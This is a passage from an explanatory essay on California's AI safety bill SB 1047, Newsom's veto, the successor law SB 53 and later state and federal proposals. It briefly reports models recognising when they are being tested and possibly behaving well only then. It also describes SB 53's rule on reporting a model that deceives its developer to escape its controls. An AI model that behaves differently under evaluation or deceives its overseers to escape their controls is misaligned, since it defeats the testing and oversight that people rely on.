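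Narayanan and Kapoor doubted the forecasts of rapid progress in AI's capabilities, but they expected companies to need "a decade or more" to work AI into their products and habits even if those forecasts proved right. Mowshowitz's argument about "never" therefore cannot refute this sceptical prediction.

Mowshowitz expected much to change with a "5-level" model, one from the generation after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, that release and other developments led him to extend his timelines modestly, though progress remained on trend. The larger changes came over the following year.

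Cotra had asked for a more precise forecast of how many Americans would say, in a good poll on 30 August 2026, that they had used an AI agent in the past month for a useful task of an hour or more, such as booking a trip or hiring a nanny. Mowshowitz answered too quickly at first, then settled on "high single digits". A year later, he wrote in *AI 128 Four Hours Until Probably Not the Apocalypse* that he still found ChatGPT Agent, one of the best-known agents, not worth the trouble, partly because he had to keep entering passwords.

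Other users in an online thread he cited mostly felt the same. Their impressions are consistent with a low figure, but they came from a few enthusiasts a year before the date of Cotra's imagined poll.

### Would people still have work?

Mowshowitz was much bolder about call centres in the Philippines. He wrote that the number of jobs "will clearly plummet", even if the best models hardly improved. Some centres had already used AI to cut training for new staff from 90 days to 30.

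He also noted that the centres' workload was still growing, which weakens the forecast. If AI lets each worker handle 50% more calls and the number of calls rises by 50%, a centre needs as many people as before. Jobs plummet only if efficiency grows much faster than demand. Mowshowitz gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to check. He was also too quick to infer what employers would do with AI from what it could do, although he had noticed that some centres were still ignoring it.

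The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that AI would first replace the least productive workers and firms. Mowshowitz agreed but thought the others might not last much longer. In chess, a human working with a computer was stronger than a computer alone for a time, but eventually the human added nothing.

Noah Smith was more hopeful in the interview where Amodei also discussed SB 1047. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than them at everything. Suppose an hour on a scarce AI system can produce $1,000 of drug research or $200 of bookkeeping, and a person can do $50 of bookkeeping in an hour. The AI is four times as productive at bookkeeping, but using it there loses $800 an hour, so a firm has the person do the bookkeeping.

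The example depends on computing being scarce. If companies build so many chips that an hour of AI costs $4, nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $1 for an hour, because the AI does four times as much. Comparative advantage still gives the person something to do, but the wage may be too low to live on. Amodei made the related point that the argument fails if AI becomes powerful enough or if people and AI need the same resources. For example, land that grows food could also hold a data centre. Mowshowitz granted that Smith could be right for a period in which computing stayed scarce and did not compete with people's needs.

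Smith then asked whether people might end up "utterly impoverished". Amodei worried that the gains might go to the owners of AI companies and that poor countries might miss out. Mowshowitz was dismayed because he thought the right word was "dead" rather than "impoverished". He thought competition would force people to hand more and more control to AI systems, which would end up with the gains. His conclusion depends on people losing political control as well as wages, because people without jobs could live on tax-funded payments or income from shares for as long as governments and courts still answered to them.

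### Was AGI decades away?

Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047, said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, was "many decades away, maybe even longer". Mowshowitz thanked him for being direct. He wrote that anyone sure of this should not worry about human extinction from AI for now and should want very little regulation.

He conceded too much. SB 1047 also addressed weapons and cyberattacks, and a model could help with those well before it could do everything a person can. Ng's forecast was a reason to doubt the more extreme dangers, but it wasn't enough to decide whether the bill was a good idea.

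Two years are too few to disprove a forecast of many decades. The models' progress in that time did make it harder to believe.

### Could anyone agree on warning signs in advance?

Cotra suggested that people with such different expectations could cooperate by agreeing in advance which observations, short of a disaster, would justify which measures. For example, if a controlled test showed that a model helped untrained people make a dangerous virus, its developer might have to stop releasing it until it had better safeguards. Someone like Ng would give up little by accepting this, since he would not expect AI to trigger the strictest measures for decades.

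Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, did not believe people would keep such an agreement. He had watched people invent red lines and then forget them as AI systems "blew through them". He compared these promises to the White Queen's rule in Lewis Carroll: jam tomorrow and jam yesterday, but never jam today. He said he might start to believe such promises if countries made them to each other in a treaty.

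Mowshowitz took his side. He argued that if someone had described the AI of 2024 to people in 2014, they would have sincerely promised to be alarmed by it, but would not have been alarmed when it arrived.

The Turing test fits this pattern, since machines passed it and people carried on as before. But nobody had promised to do anything when they did. Yudkowsky's experience is mostly of informal lines like that one, and his exception for treaties suggests that a line might hold if someone had the power to enforce it. SB 1047 would have provided some enforcement by letting the attorney general hold developers to their own safety plans. But the developers would still have drawn the lines themselves, and could have moved them when they reviewed their plans each year.

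## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what became of its ideas?

Newsom first discussed SB 1047 in public on 17 September, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. Marc Benioff, the software company's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. Newsom had 38 AI bills on his desk, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), and he signed several bills against deepfakes on stage.

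He was much less enthusiastic about SB 1047. He wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", as Fortune (2024) quoted him, and he feared a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he also said he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket responded by cutting the bill's chances from 46% to 20% that day, as Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

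Newsom still presented himself as undecided. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he had watched two leading figures in AI argue backstage over whether he should sign, and that days before the veto he joked that the answer depended on "who the last person on the call was".

### The reasons he gave

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he first objected that the bill's duties depended on the cost and amount of computing used to develop a system, when perhaps they should depend on its actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous or more so.

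Newsom had a point about small models. A model trained only on genetic sequences can need far less computing than a general chatbot and still be useful to someone designing a virus. SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted any such model that was cheap to train. But the remedy for that is to add rules for small models, so it is a poor reason to have none for large ones.

It also fits badly with his worry at Dreamforce that the bill would discourage open-source developers, many of them small. Mowshowitz asked whether a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answered, "Of course not." Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text.

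Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use AI. He said it took no account of whether a system worked in a "high-risk environment", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was Ng's argument for regulating uses. It suits harms such as a hospital's software turning away the wrong patient better than it suits the weapons and cyberattacks in SB 1047. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions and only concerned whether a model was safe to release. He exaggerated slightly, since audits and incident reports would have continued after release, but he was right that developers would not have needed to assess each use separately.

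Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked such a basis, given the researchers who had helped to write it. Their expertise didn't fully answer Newsom's objection, because reliable tests for many of these dangers did not yet exist. But developers' published plans and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom said he needed.

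Newsom also conceded a great deal to the bill's supporters in his veto message. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. That contradicted both OpenAI's main argument against the bill and Lofgren, who praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level.

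### The case for the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". It asked for future laws to follow national standards and for more enforcement against already illegal uses of AI.

Mowshowitz used share prices to answer the claim about innovation. He argued that if SB 1047 had threatened the AI industry, Nvidia's shares should have risen when the bill's chances fell on 17 September, or on the first trading day after the veto. He saw no substantial movement on either day. This is decent evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for the industry, but a modest cost to a few developers would have been too small to distinguish from the ordinary daily movement of such large companies' shares.

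Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, gave a more careful defence in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He thought SB 1047 tried to do too much, and that only one of its main parts, liability, had received much public debate. He was right about the identity checks on cloud customers, which hardly anyone had discussed even though they would have affected companies that built no AI models.

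But Ball was also alarmed by the alternative Newsom seemed to favour, which was to regulate uses of AI. He feared that businesses would then have to file paperwork whenever they found a new use. Limiting the rules to "high stakes" uses would not help much, because officials define such terms broadly. American policy on "critical infrastructure", for instance, covers casinos and ballparks. Mowshowitz agreed and pointed to AB 2013, a bill Newsom had just signed, which requires developers to publish details of their training data. It has no exemption for small or open-source developers, whom Newsom had said he wanted to protect from SB 1047.

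Ball suggested splitting up SB 1047 and trying to agree on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. Mowshowitz was more pessimistic and expected the next bill to target uses of AI and be worse for everybody.

### Did political pressure decide it?

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), published in Politico, relies mostly on named people who knew Californian politics. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed to the state's budget, which swings with the income tax that technology workers and investors pay. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, thought a governor who might run for president would be afraid to anger rich donors. Both women offered informed guesses about Newsom's motives, and neither claimed to know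 what he had been thinking. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected the idea that the governor had to be the industry's friend or its enemy.

The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. It also reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

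One of the donors was the investor Ron Conway. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, considered him the person most likely to have been owed a favour. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in Transformer, added that Conway owned stakes in several AI companies and that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist.

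All this shows that the opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to listen, but not that he would otherwise have signed the bill. Conway had also supported Wiener and had invested in Anthropic, which had cautiously favoured the bill. Some of the Hollywood figures who wanted Newsom to sign had also given him money.

His record suggests a simpler explanation. He probably thought SB 1047 would hurt an industry he valued, and it helped that his donors and several powerful Democrats thought so too. The danger of small models was probably the least important of his reasons. Newsom had admired the technology industry since the 1990s and had twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks. But he did not always do what the industry wanted. The same month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections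 of trade groups that represented Meta and Google.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that three academics would help him find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Li had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, told Politico that she doubted the effort would produce anything meaningful. Li replied that if running a start-up was a conflict of interest, so was the much larger role of the big technology companies.

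The result was better than Olle had feared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but recommended much of what SB 1047's supporters had wanted. Under its recommendations, developers would publish more about their safety practices, outsiders would be able to check their claims, employees who raise concerns would be protected, and the state would collect incident reports. Its reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had signed the petition for a veto.

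The group also argued that lawmakers should not wait for harm before acting, and that good evidence could include theory, simulations and the history of other industries. "We do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode", they wrote, to predict that it would do great damage. This argument weakened the distinction Newsom had drawn at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks.

New evidence had also emerged by then. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models from several developers had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, and safety assessments could be misleading if a model behaves well only during tests.

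The report's discussion of compute thresholds partly supported both sides. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing than before, which supported Newsom's worry about cheaper models. But Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". They advised lawmakers to include a way to change the thresholds' values and, if necessary, what they measured.

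### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An early version covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, much as Ball had advised. Wiener added safety plans and incident reports in July, after the working group published its report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

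The following comparison draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
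| Published safety plan | Required, and no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Required, and the developer must follow it, but no ban on release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents |
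| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty of care |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The most important loss is the duty not to release a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company must explain how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It breaks the law if it ignores its own plan or makes materially false statements about that plan. But a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied. Ordinary negligence law still applies, so someone hurt by a model could sue, but SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general seek an early court order over a lack of reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have.

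SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required a report within three days if the theft of a model's weights demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is of little use. The working group had recommended beginning with a "tightly defined set of harms" to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, but the theft of a leading model's weights is not trivial.

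The newer law goes further in a few places. If, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody was harmed. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it.

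An earlier draft of SB 53 would have kept mandatory audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. It also dropped the checks on cloud customers and left CalCompute as a plan that depended on later funding.

The law's penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one, though a company could incur several. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish basic information and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Under SB 1047, the first penalty for the 29-day training run in the earlier example could have reached about $14 million.

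### Did SB 53 answer the veto's objections?

SB 53, the 2025 law, mostly did not address Newsom's objection that covering only large models could create a false sense of security. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold, which focuses it even more on the biggest companies. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

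SB 53 also does not distinguish between a model that runs a power grid and one that writes advertisements. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, which partly provides the adaptability Newsom wanted, but it can only recommend changes. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold directly.

SB 53 does better on evidence. It followed a scientific report that Newsom had commissioned, and its main purpose is to collect information. Newsom stressed the report in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) and did not mention small models. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the law in a joint statement, which appears in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

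Newsom could reasonably say that the evidence of danger had grown in the meantime. But the two bills differed most in how much they demanded of developers, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the burden on industry had mattered more to Newsom than the gaps in coverage. Mowshowitz was wrong, however, to expect that rules about uses would come next, as California passed another law about the largest models.

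### What has happened since

It is too early to judge SB 53 by its results. Its clearest effect so far is that large developers must follow their published safety plans until they publish a change and a reason for it. Companies used to publish these plans voluntarily and could abandon them without legal consequences. The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

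An early dispute exposed a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, which is that vague rules are harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

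New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban much like SB 1047's on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

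Illinois's SB 315 includes the third-party audits that California dropped. These would address the main weakness of SB 53, which leaves the state largely dependent on whistleblowers and the companies' own accounts to learn whether companies are following their plans. But the audits will be only as good as the standards auditors use, and they can't accomplish much if a company commits to very little in its plan.

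Federal law could still override all of these. SB 53 does not apply where Congress pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of the ones it requires. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

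By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, which SB 1047 did not. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
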